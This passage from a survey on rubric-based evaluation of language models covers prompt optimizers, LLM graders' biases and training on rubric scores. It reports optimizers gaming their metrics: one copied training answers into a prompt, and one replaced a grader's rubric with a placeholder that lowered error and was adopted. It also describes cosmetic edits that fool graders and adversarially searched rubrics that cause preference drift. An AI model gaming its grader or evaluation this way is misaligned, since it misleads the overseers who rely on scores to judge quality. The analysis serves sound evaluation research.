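| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

Including the rubric in the prompt raised every score by 31 to 46 points. With it, the smallest model scored 71.0% in medicine, compared with 48.4% for the best of the four models without it. The rubric raised the small model's score without any further medical training, because it listed what the answer would be graded on. A criterion such as "explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" also states the fact itself.

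Rezaei and colleagues then tried to make the gain permanent by training each model to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it. This raised scores by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, which they estimate is about 20% and 11% of the gain from showing the rubric. These shares are rough because the models' starting scores differ between the two sets of results. Some of the shortfall may come from the training method. But a rubric for a single question also reflects its author's choices, and a model can't infer all of those from the question.

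A model can also guess the criteria and then try to meet them. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write criteria, partly by rewarding it when its criteria resembled the doctors' rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. When the model's criteria guided the answers, the score on HealthBench was 27.9%, compared with 26.3% for the untrained base model. A version trained without seeing any HealthBench rubrics scored 24.7%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that the training helped by teaching the model what HealthBench's doctors tend to ask for.

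*ClinAlign* (2026) reports that several models scored higher on difficult HealthBench cases, without additional training, when they could call a tool that supplied general principles and criteria derived from those principles. General principles also apply to questions that have no rubric, so this guidance could improve answers in real use too.

### When meeting the rubric is success

For some claims, a model that satisfies the rubric has done what the evaluator asked, and there is no need to explain away its score. Suppose a hospital requires every discharge letter to list the patient's medicines, the date of the next appointment and a phone number. It can put these requirements in the prompt, check the letters against the same list and truthfully report that 98% of them comply. The requirements are the goal, and the hospital will have them for every future letter.

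The objection fails if the claim is that the system has become more capable. The smallest Qwen model beat the largest only because it had the rubric and the largest didn't. When both have it, the largest wins again, 91.6% to 71.0%. Comparing two systems' scores is informative about the systems themselves only if both received the same information.

Someone using the product is also unlikely to have a rubric written for their question. A person who could tell the model to mention paracetamol and the kidneys wouldn't need to ask whether ibuprofen is safe. So a score obtained with the rubric in the prompt doesn't predict how good the answers patients get will be, even if the rubric improved every graded answer.

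A general criterion, such as "Every citation must support the sentence it follows," applies to any research report, so a developer can leave it in the prompt permanently. If the model then cites better on new topics, the evaluator can fairly say that the system as a whole (the model and its prompt) has improved at citing, even though the model itself hasn't changed. That claim needs evidence from tasks that weren't used to write the prompt.

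### How automatic prompt optimization works

Developers increasingly leave the rewriting to a program. Most such programs, called prompt optimizers, repeat the same few steps:

1. A language model proposes a new version of the prompt, often after reading examples of where the current version lost points.
2. The system attempts a small set of tasks with the new version, and a grader scores the results.
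3. The optimizer keeps the new version if it scored well enough and discards it otherwise.
4. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The developer then gets the version with the best score on a validation set, a separate group of tasks for choosing between versions.

A prompt optimizer selects changes only by the grader's score. It keeps any addition that raises the score, which may be a description of the user, a list of rubric items, or a style of formatting that the grader overrates. An optimizer that can read the training tasks may also copy their answers into the prompt.

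### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied how much of an optimizer's gain carries over to new topics. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. It has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes the report and one for a researcher that searches the articles. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the stronger GPT-5.5 proposed rewrites of the prompts.

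The score for each report was

R = gate × (w₁ × link + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × support + w₄ × numbering)

The gate is zero if the answer is wrong, so good citations can't make up for it. The other terms measure whether the cited pages exist in the collection, are relevant to the claim, and support it, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judged relevance and support, and helped set the gate.

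Lumer and colleagues used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 held-out tasks, with no topic shared between groups. The optimizer, an existing program called GEPA, ran the agent 240 times and produced six rewrites of the agent's prompt. On the validation tasks, the best rewrite raised the average score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the held-out tasks, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The improvement is real by this measure, but the validation gain was about 2.6 times as large as the held-out gain.

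The winning prompt's long sections of "known facts" seemed to explain the difference. They paired training questions with their answers, such as the date of a central bank's policy decision, and made up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. The share of memorized text rose with the validation score across successive versions.

But the answer key didn't seem to help. Lumer and colleagues tested the winning prompt on the 24 training questions whose answers it could have contained, and it beat the original prompt by 0.090, about the same as on new topics. On 96 new questions they wrote about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics in the key and 0.154 for the others. Some answers in the key didn't match the benchmark's. The agent had also passed the gate on about 92% of the training questions with the original prompt, so a list of answers could add little.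 An agent that couldn't look things up might benefit more from one.

The study's design supports the same conclusion. The key held answers to training questions, but the validation tasks covered other topics, so the key is very unlikely to have raised the validation score directly.

Lumer and colleagues instead blame regressional Goodhart, because the optimizer chose the winning prompt by a noisy grader's scores on only 24 tasks. The spread in their held-out results implies that a prompt's gain on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so the validation gain of 0.202 is about 1.9 standard errors above the held-out gain. A gap that large would be surprising for a prompt chosen in advance, but less so for the best of several.

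Repeating the whole optimization two more times gave further support to this explanation.

| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) All three prompts did better on new topics, by 0.107 on average, but the gap between the two gains varied almost fivefold, as one would expect if it is mostly luck. This explanation rests partly on ruling out others, because Lumer and colleagues didn't test whether a larger validation set would shrink the gap. In a separate experiment, they scored every answer three times to average out the grader's inconsistency, and the gap stayed about the same (0.049, compared with 0.043 for single scoring). So the small number of tasks may matter more than the noisy grader, though two runs per setting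 are too few to be sure.

Only a short set of rules in the prompt did carry over. The agent should put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection and number the citations in order. To see whether a person could have written this by hand, Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from the winning prompt and kept the rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the rules scored 0.047 higher than the original prompt and the full version scored 0.083 higher, so the rules recovered about 57% of the gain. That percentage is imprecise because the interval for the rules' gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106, and the remaining 0.036 could also be chance. A person writing from scratch would also have had to think of the rules.

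The optimizer found these rules only when it received detailed feedback. The default feedback included a separate result for each criterion and the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. With this feedback, the optimized prompts gained an average of 0.075 on 120 held-out tasks. When the optimizer received only one overall number, they lost 0.021. A total of 0.6 doesn't show whether the agent lost points for broken links or unsupported claims, so the optimizer had nothing specific to fix. The prompts still gained 0.079 when the scores were coarser but the criteria stayed separate. Each average comes from two runs, so only the contrast between detailed feedback and a single number deserves much weight.

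This suggests that telling an optimizer the criteria does not always invite gaming. The optimizer here learned general criteria for good citation, which helped on new topics, whereas most of the gain in the Qwen experiment depended on having the rubric for that particular question.

A shared bias could still have inflated the result, since OpenAI made the agent, the optimizer's model and the judges. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. One of the researchers also labeled a sample of citations by hand and agreed with the original judge of factual support 80% of the time. Both checks are small. The score for factual support rose from 0.53 to 0.62 on a held-out subset, so even the improved agent often cited pages that didn't back up its claims.

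### A prompt gain that survived other graders

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, ran a broader check with graders from several companies. Their optimizer runs two prompts on the same question, and a language model picks the better answer without an answer key.

Comparing every pair of 50 prompts many times would be expensive, so the optimizer has to choose its duels carefully. For prompts i and j, it counts the wins W_ij of i over j, and describes its belief about the chance that i beats j with the distribution

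Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1)

If prompt i has won six duels and lost two, the distribution for its win probability is Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.7 but is still wide. The optimizer first picks a prompt that could plausibly beat the most others, then picks an opponent that this prompt hasn't clearly beaten. Both choices use random draws from the distributions. After the duel, the optimizer updates the counts. Occasionally it has a model write variations on the current leader. The final winner is the prompt that beats the most opponents more than half the time.

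Llama 3.3 both judged the duels and did the final grading on MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. The winning prompts might therefore have produced answers that only Llama would score highly. To test this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from their optimizer and ten from a competing one called SPO. They kept the answers fixed and had other models score them from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

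| Grader | Duel optimizer | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The lead held with every grader, although it was half as large with the newest one. This is good evidence that biases particular to Llama don't explain the result. But the table compares two optimizers, so it doesn't show how much either gained over an ordinary prompt. The graders may also share a bias, for example toward thorough-sounding answers. Ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers and agreed with Llama 87% of the time on average, but Wu and colleagues had selected pairs to which Llama gave different scores. They acknowledge that their method may favor styles the judge scores highly.

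The multiple-choice results are less open to this doubt, because an answer key determined the final accuracy. On one logic task, Web of Lies, accuracy rose from 76.6% without a special prompt to 94.2% with the optimized one. On a task about tracking seven shuffled objects, it rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. The optimizer had no access to the key, and the test questions were separate from those it tuned on, though of the same type. On two of the 16 tasks, the optimized prompt did slightly worse than no special prompt.

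The quality of the judge limited what the optimizer could find. On a geometry task, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the duel optimizer did worse than SPO. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 87% of the time, and with it as the judge, the duel optimizer did better than SPO.

### What raised the score of a medical system

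Companies usually change several things at once, which makes a gain harder to interpret. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical system that their company, TietAI, developed using HealthBench Professional. This OpenAI benchmark has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, each with its own rubric. MDIA has several separately prompted components that run on Google's Gemini models. One gathers evidence, another passes the case to a specialist or a generalist, and others write and check the answer.

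With GPT-5.4 as the grader, MDIA scored 62.7%. OpenAI reports 59.0% for its ChatGPT for Clinicians and 43.7% for physicians' answers. MDIA's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and OpenAI gives none for ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the 3.7-point lead could be due to chance.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco scored most versions with two graders, which makes it possible to separate some of the changes. The figures are percentage points.

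| Change | GPT-5.4 as grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the whole conversation | +7.9 | +6.6 |
| Running all components, with new search rules and citation markers | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Setting a length target | +1.1 | −1.9 |

The largest gain came from giving the system the whole conversation. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user follows up on an earlier message, for instance by asking about a diet and then requesting a table of permitted foods. The test software had been passing on only the last message, so the system had to make the table without being told which diet it was for. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report gains of 6.3 and 5.0 points from fixing this, but they also switched to a newer Gemini model between the two versions they compared. The figures in the table come from an intermediate version that already used the new model but still received only the last message.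 The gain is legitimate because real users expect a chatbot to remember what they just said. But a comparison with ChatGPT for Clinicians is fair only if OpenAI's test also passed on the whole conversation, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco couldn't find out whether it did.

The effect of adding specialist facts is much less clear. The developers found that 94% of the points lost on desirable criteria involved missing specialist knowledge. They wrote prompts full of such knowledge for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology, partly because scores in those fields had the most room to improve. They credit the specialist branches with a gain of 3.1 points, but their version history shows a rise of only 0.7 or 1.1 points at that stage, depending on the grader. They also say that these early tests ran only the first component, so the specialist branches weren't active.

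Some of the added facts closely resembled points in the rubric. The system's drug safety check includes a warning about dental work after cancer treatment and a change in guidelines on preventing heart infections. Both subjects appear in the paper's list of rubric points that the system had missed. Such facts may well help real patients, but the developers tuned and tested MDIA on the same 525 cases, so its score doesn't measure whether they help with other questions.

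The length target cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In the paper's tables, GPT-5.4's score went up and Gemini's went down, although according to a footnote both rose. The benchmark deducts points for long answers, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that the shorter answers avoided about 4.7 points of deductions. Since the score rose by only 1.1 points, the content probably scored lower than before.

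Changing the grader mattered more than most changes to the system. GPT-5.4 gave the version before the length target 61.7%, and Gemini gave the same answers 67.7%. The citation markers may also have raised the scores. TietAI added them so that its website could display sources, but Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that the markers also make an answer look better supported to a grader. They didn't measure that effect separately.

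Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit the overall improvement to the system's architecture, meaning the way its components work together. They count the handling of whole conversations as part of the architecture, although elsewhere they call it a fix to the test software. The best evidence for their view is the 3.9-point rise when all the components first ran together, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. With Gemini as the grader, the full system only matched the single component, and the new search rules and citation markers were added at the same time. The architecture may have helped, but handling whole conversations is the only change that showed a clear gain under both graders.

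One of their failed attempts, a new rule for handling brief requests, seemed to add 3.4 points on a sample of 50 cases. On all 525, it lowered the score by 2.5 points with Gemini as the grader and 2.7 with GPT-5.4. The rule helped with surgical questions but hurt in several other specialties, such as rheumatology and pediatrics.

### Generic advice that helped one task and hurt another

Advice that sounds good for any task can have the same mixed effect. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several standard prompt additions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The three tasks, with 30 cases each, were extracting data in strict JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions such as how many sentences to write. The table shows how many cases Qwen passed.

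| Prompt | Data extraction | Answers from documents | Following instructions | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Generic rules after the question | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |

With the generic rules, Qwen did far better at extraction and far worse at answering from documents. The extraction gain came mostly from formatting, much like the gain from the answer-format instruction on GPQA. With the original prompt, the models often wrapped correct-looking data in explanations or formatting marks, and the software rejected anything that wasn't pure JSON.

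The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance on 30 cases, but it may overstate the loss in quality. Commey's software checked only for citation markers and expected words, so an accurate answer without a marker would fail. The cases were partly generated from templates, each ran only once, and both models are small and old. Under the same rules, Llama 3's score on the document questions rose from 19 to 22. The results therefore show only that a developer can't assume generic rules are harmless.

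With the full system prompt, Qwen's total score rose from 50 to 65, but the number of acceptable answers from documents fell from 26 to 16. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed this drop. A company whose product answers questions from its own documents would have made that product worse by adopting the prompt with the higher total.

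## How graders apply a rubric, and what rewording it changes

Replacing the grader changed MDIA's score by six points, even though MDIA's answers stayed the same. The wording of an LLM grader's prompt can also raise or lower a score.

### What a grader receives and returns

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a typical grading prompt. For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, it would contain these parts in this order:

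| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task description | Write feedback on the answer using only the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Reference answer (optional) | A good answer to the question, labeled with its score |
| Rubric | The quality to judge, with a description of each score from 1 to 5 |
| Question | Is ibuprofen safe with these tablets? |
| Answer | The text to grade |

The grader returns a few sentences of feedback and a number, and a program extracts the number. With a checklist, the prompt lists criteria instead of score levels.

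The evaluator can put all the criteria in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on role-play dialogues with up to 20 known problems. Graders that checked everything at once never found more than about 15. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the graders then reported one or two problems in dialogues that had none.

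Splitting up a rubric doesn't reliably bring scores closer to those of experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares five grading methods on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of harmful requests. Giving the grader the original rubric in one prompt worked best overall. Breaking the rubric into weighted subcriteria consistently did worse, and checking listed items separately had no consistent advantage. The graders were models of the GPT-4.1 generation, so newer models may handle complicated set-ups better.

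### Whether the verdict depends on the criterion

If a criterion changes to its opposite, the verdict should usually change too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations from HealthBench with a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept each answer fixed and had another model reverse the criterion. The grader changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another.

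In a second test, the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. A model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader's verdict reversed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

In the first test, a grader that tossed a coin for each verdict would have changed its verdict half the time. The actual grader did so much less often, which suggests that many of its verdicts depended on something other than the criterion, such as a general impression of the answer or a tendency to give most criteria the same mark.

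Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, though. For example, if "says that ibuprofen is safe with these tablets" becomes "says that ibuprofen is unsafe with these tablets", an answer that takes no position fails both. The manual checks may also have missed some mistakes by Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the test items. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current large model ignores a criterion.

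Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted verdicts better than chance from the criterion's text alone. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers about ibuprofen will mention blood pressure, but few will give a correct dose of an alternative.

### Surface polish and overall impressions

Irrelevant information still affects recent graders. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), graders rated edited images from 1 to 10 on how well they followed the editing instructions. Compared with a sham cue, a cue suggesting that an image was popular raised the average rating by 0.45 with GPT-5.5 and by 0.44 with Gemini 3.5, about 5% of the scale's range. Naming a model as an authority had much less effect, at most 0.13 in either direction. Text graders may react differently, but the result makes it hard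 to assume that newer models no longer have such biases.

A rubric can make it easier to mislead a grader with presentation. Li, Wang and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, and had a model rewrite the weaker one to look more like what the rubric asked for without changing its meaning. Cosmetic edits aimed at a rubric's headings can raise the scores of flawed answers.

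On the original pairs, giving graders the rubric made five of the six more accurate at picking the better answer, with changes ranging from −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. On the edited pairs, the rubric made all six less accurate, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The edits reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.9 points without the rubric and 7.3 points with it.

These differences are fairly small, and some edits may have improved the weaker answer despite the instruction to preserve its meaning. They are still a concern for anyone tuning a prompt, because an optimizer can exploit even a small advantage if it is repeatable.

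The same graders were also prone to a halo effect, giving similar marks on different criteria even when an answer was clearly weaker on some of them. They also tended to overlook qualities that the rubric didn't list. In a creative-writing test, edits that exploited such omissions raised the score by at least half a point in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the grader, compared with 4% to 19% without the edits. If a rubric for medical advice omits brevity, the grader may therefore give brevity less weight than it would with no rubric.

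### Order and example scores

Li, Dou and colleagues measured how many scores changed when they altered the grading prompt but not the answers. Their starting prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The ranges below cover up to four collections of answers.

| Change to the grading prompt | GPT-4o scores that changed | Qwen3-8B scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
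| Describe the scores from 5 to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| Describe the scores in random order | 19–28% | 34–37% |
| Use letters instead of numbers | 18–20% | 28–37% |
| Add a reference answer labeled 5 | 46% | 36–41% |

Most of GPT-4o's changed scores moved by one point. Some may have changed by chance, since the study didn't compare these changes with those from running the same prompt twice. The study reversed the order of the score-level descriptions, not a list of separate criteria, so it doesn't establish whether graders treat the first criterion on a checklist differently.

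Reversing the order didn't make GPT-4o less accurate. Its correlation with human scores rose slightly on the two collections that had them, from 0.57 to 0.58 on one and from 0.55 to 0.58 on the other. The order matters when an evaluator compares scores from before and after rewording the grading prompt.

The scores attached to example answers had a larger effect. The researchers began the study after they added one sample answer worth 4 points to a financial assistant's grading prompt and saw the scores of unrelated answers shift. In their experiments, labeling a reference answer with any score from 1 to 4 moved several graders' scores toward that number. Labeling it 5 changed more GPT-4o scores than any other alteration, but it also generally produced the best agreement with people. So an evaluator can't tell from the number of changed scores whether a new grading prompt is better or worse.

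### Giving the number before the reason

A language model writes its reply in order, so if the format puts the score first, the reasons it writes afterwards can't affect the score. The prompt used by Li, Dou and colleagues avoids this by asking for the feedback first.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on automatic prompt optimization, Wahi (2026) measured how the order of the score and rationale affected a grader of code quality. The grader rated 54 folders of code from 1 to 5. Wahi revised its instructions four times, then moved the rationale ahead of the score without changing the rubric's wording.

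| Round | Change | Exact matches with reference scores, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewording the rubric had no measurable effect, while changing the order added five exact matches over the previous round. However, these results come from single runs with one family of models. Senior engineers gave the reference scores for 15 of the folders, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so the table mostly shows agreement between two models. The gain from reordering may also be smaller for graders that reason at length before replying.

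Dev and colleagues found much the same on four other benchmarks, which somewhat strengthens the evidence that rewording seldom helps. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, or running a prompt optimizer on it, often moved scores further from the experts' scores. The optimizer tended to overfit to the artificial examples it was tuned on.

### A deleted rubric that passed the test

An early version of Wahi's optimizer replaced the grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without ratings, and the harness filled in a default score of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimizer adopted the placeholder. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

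Suppose engineers give four programs scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and an overly generous grader gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The grader is off by 1.25 points on average, although it correctly identifies the best program. A grader that gave every program a 3 would be off by only 0.5 points on average, but it wouldn't distinguish any of the programs. Checking whether the scores vary would expose this fault, as would measuring whether the grader ranks the programs correctly.

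### How a reworded rubric can pass validation and fail elsewhere

A rubric can also fail without producing any suspicious scores. Evaluators normally test new wording on a benchmark of answers that people have already judged, and adopt it if the grader agrees with people at least as often as before. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found wordings that pass this test but make the grader much less accurate on other material, a problem they call rubric-induced preference drift.

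Let B(R) be the share of benchmark cases in which a grader using rubric R agrees with people, and let T(R) be the same share for the target domain, meaning the material on which the evaluator will actually use the rubric. Changing R to R′ causes drift if

B(R′) ≥ B(R) − ε and T(R′) < T(R) − τ

ε is the small loss the evaluator tolerates on the benchmark, and τ is the loss on the target that counts as drift. Ordinary validation checks only the benchmark loss, because the evaluator has no human judgments for the target.

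In the worst case, Qwen3-14B had to choose the less harmful of two answers. The edited rubric raised its agreement with people on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6%, but lowered it on the target by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is little better than chance. For rubrics about helpfulness, the largest loss was 9.5 points.

Validation can miss such a loss when the benchmark has a different mix of cases from the target. In the following invented example, the new rubric favors answers that avoid practical advice, which helps slightly on openly dangerous requests but hurts a lot on everyday questions.

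| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on dangerous requests | 70% | 73% |
| Agreement on everyday questions | 80% | 40% |
| Benchmark average, with 5% everyday questions | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Target average, with 70% everyday questions | 77.0% | 49.9% |

One of the real edits worked similarly. A user had seen two people steal from a car and asked whether to report them. With the original rubric, the grader preferred an answer that recommended reporting. The edited rubric described answers without actionable information as safer, and the grader switched to an answer that said it depends and that reporting might not be worth it.

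Reading the rubrics might not have revealed the problem. When Ding and colleagues had a separate language model compare the deliberately harmful rubrics with the originals, it chose the harmful ones every time. The wording that caused the 27.9-point loss also lowered other graders' agreement on the same target, from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma 3 and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained on a drifted grader's choices won only about 40% of comparisons on target material against models trained with the original rubric.

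However, the researchers searched for these rubrics deliberately. Their program generated many versions, discarded those that failed the benchmark and kept the one that did the most damage on the target. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire*, in the version listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, presents drift as a possible result of natural refinements.

Ordinary refinement had much smaller effects. When a model reworded the rubrics without feedback on the results, agreement on the target fell in nine of twelve combinations of grader and dataset and rose in three. The changes ranged from −5.0 to +3.7 points. In the case with the 27.9-point loss, this sort of rewording lowered agreement by only 2.4 points. A careful evaluator can expect drift of a few points, which is still as large as many of the gains developers report.

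### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Other faults exist before anyone rewords the rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, collected 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. They used a language model to draft a list of failure types from the experts' critiques, and the experts revised it until further rubrics produced no new types. The examples in this table were invented for the ibuprofen question.

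| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is clear," with no explanation of what counts as clear |
| Ungrounded verification | "All drug facts are correct," with no facts to check against |
| Bundled requirements | One all-or-nothing criterion for naming an alternative, mentioning the kidneys and being brief |
| Missing criteria | The user asks for two sentences, but nothing checks the length |
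| Rigidity | The answer must use the word "hypertension" |
| Redundancy | Two criteria both reward the blood pressure warning |
| Hackability | "Lists at least ten side effects," with no check that they are relevant |
| Misalignment | "Explains who discovered ibuprofen" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for headings and one for saying whether the medicine is safe |

Subjective, ungrounded and bundled criteria tend to make graders disagree, so an evaluator can notice them by comparing graders' scores. With the other six, graders can all agree on a misleading score.

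A rubric written by experts may still have poorly chosen weights. Aich and colleagues examined expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks and could compare the criteria's weights with their importance in 48 of them. In 10 of the 48, criteria with larger weights tended to be less essential. However, the importance ratings came from a model playing five experts, and five yes-or-no votes per criterion give only a rough ranking. A few of the 10 may appear backwards only because of chance or that model's ratings.

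Asking a model to find the flaw in a rubric isn't very reliable either. The researchers deliberately damaged sound rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis for 56.7% of the rubrics it saw. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. A statistical classifier identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, but it used measurements of how each rubric differed from its undamaged original, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

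Automatic measures of rubric quality can also be bad targets for optimization. Merging several criteria into one raised the criteria's average relevance, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A program tuned to write rubrics with high average relevance would tend to produce bundled criteria, which are one of the nine failures.

### When the choice of grader hardly matters

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of LLM graders. Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including short answers, essays, proofs and descriptions of drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times.

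Lin found that differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences in how lenient graders were overall explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from particular graders being more or less lenient with particular answers. More reasoning effort raised Luna's average score as a writer from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the average score either model gave as a grader by less than 0.01.

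The graders also passed two basic checks. They always gave an empty answer sheet zero, and they gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. More expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were no more consistent as graders.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Reliability here is the share of the variance that comes from differences between answers, so a value of 1 means the graders are interchangeable.

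| What the grader received besides the question and the answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer (where one existed), criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer, which lets the grader compare two texts instead of first working out the correct answer. Removing the official answer raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, and on questions that graders could check only against a key, it shrank the gaps between writers to about a third of their former size. A math question that the graders could solve themselves was unaffected.

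Graders agree more with people when they have a reference answer that would earn full marks, but many tasks have no official answer. A doctor could write a good reference answer to a question about ibuprofen, and another good answer might still recommend something different. Li, Wang and colleagues found that graders with a reference often penalize valid solutions that depart from it.

The figure of 95.6% also depends on how different the answers are. Some of the variation between answers arose because the writers found some questions harder than others. A developer comparing two versions of a prompt will usually see much smaller differences. If the variance between answers were a tenth as large and the graders' inconsistencies stayed the same, the answers' share would fall to 9.56 / (9.56 + 4.5), or 68%. If the variance were a hundredth as large, the share would be 18%.

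Lin observed a version of this on six questions whose exam boards had published no scoring rubric. The graders disagreed about as much as they did on most of the other questions, but the scores they gave different answers were much closer together, and reliability was only 0.466.

Even in this study, the average score ranged from 0.845 with one configuration of Opus 5 as the grader to 0.889 with one configuration of Luna. An evaluator who changed graders between two tests could mistake that 4.4-point gap for a change in quality.

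### Why longer answers scored higher

Lin's data don't clearly show that graders favor length. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was typically between 0.60 and 0.74. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, and their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Luna's answers also improved greatly with reasoning effort while staying about the same length.

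Lin's explanation matches the earlier example of causal Goodhart. On a given question, longer answers tend to cover more of the required points, but a wordier model doesn't necessarily cover more of them. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The comparison makes a large length bonus unlikely, but it involves only two model families. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in substance, a small length bonus could have made up the difference. Length is hard to separate from content when comparing different writers, and statistical corrections for length have the same problem. Padding the same answer without adding information would be a more direct test.

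### Consistent graders and invalid rubrics

Agreement among Lin's graders can't reveal a mistake in the rubric. If an official answer were wrong, every competent grader would reject the correct answers, and reliability could still be almost perfect. A rubric with no criterion for brevity could produce equally consistent scores. No human examiner marked the answers, so the study doesn't establish that the scores match a teacher's. The graders scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another under every rubric, and the data don't show whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't judge prose.

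In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), GPT-4o and four other models of its generation applied human rubrics. Their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and for responses to instructions, around 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers, which require specialist knowledge to judge.

In a separate test, the models wrote their own rubrics and applied them with and without sample scores in the prompt. GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed 92% of the time on the biomedical summaries, its highest agreement on any of the four collections. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.53, perhaps because GPT-4o gave most summaries nearly the same score. Nearly uniform scores produce high agreement, just as the default score of 3 would have.

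## Training a model on rubric scores

Besides rewriting the prompt, a developer can train the model on rubric scores, which changes how it answers every question. Training optimizes for the score far more strongly than a search over a few dozen prompts does. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the grader marked about a million answers per training run, and each verdict could change the model slightly.

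### From graded answers to a changed model

Most researchers in this area use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A grader marks every answer against the question's rubric, which gives answer i a score R_i.
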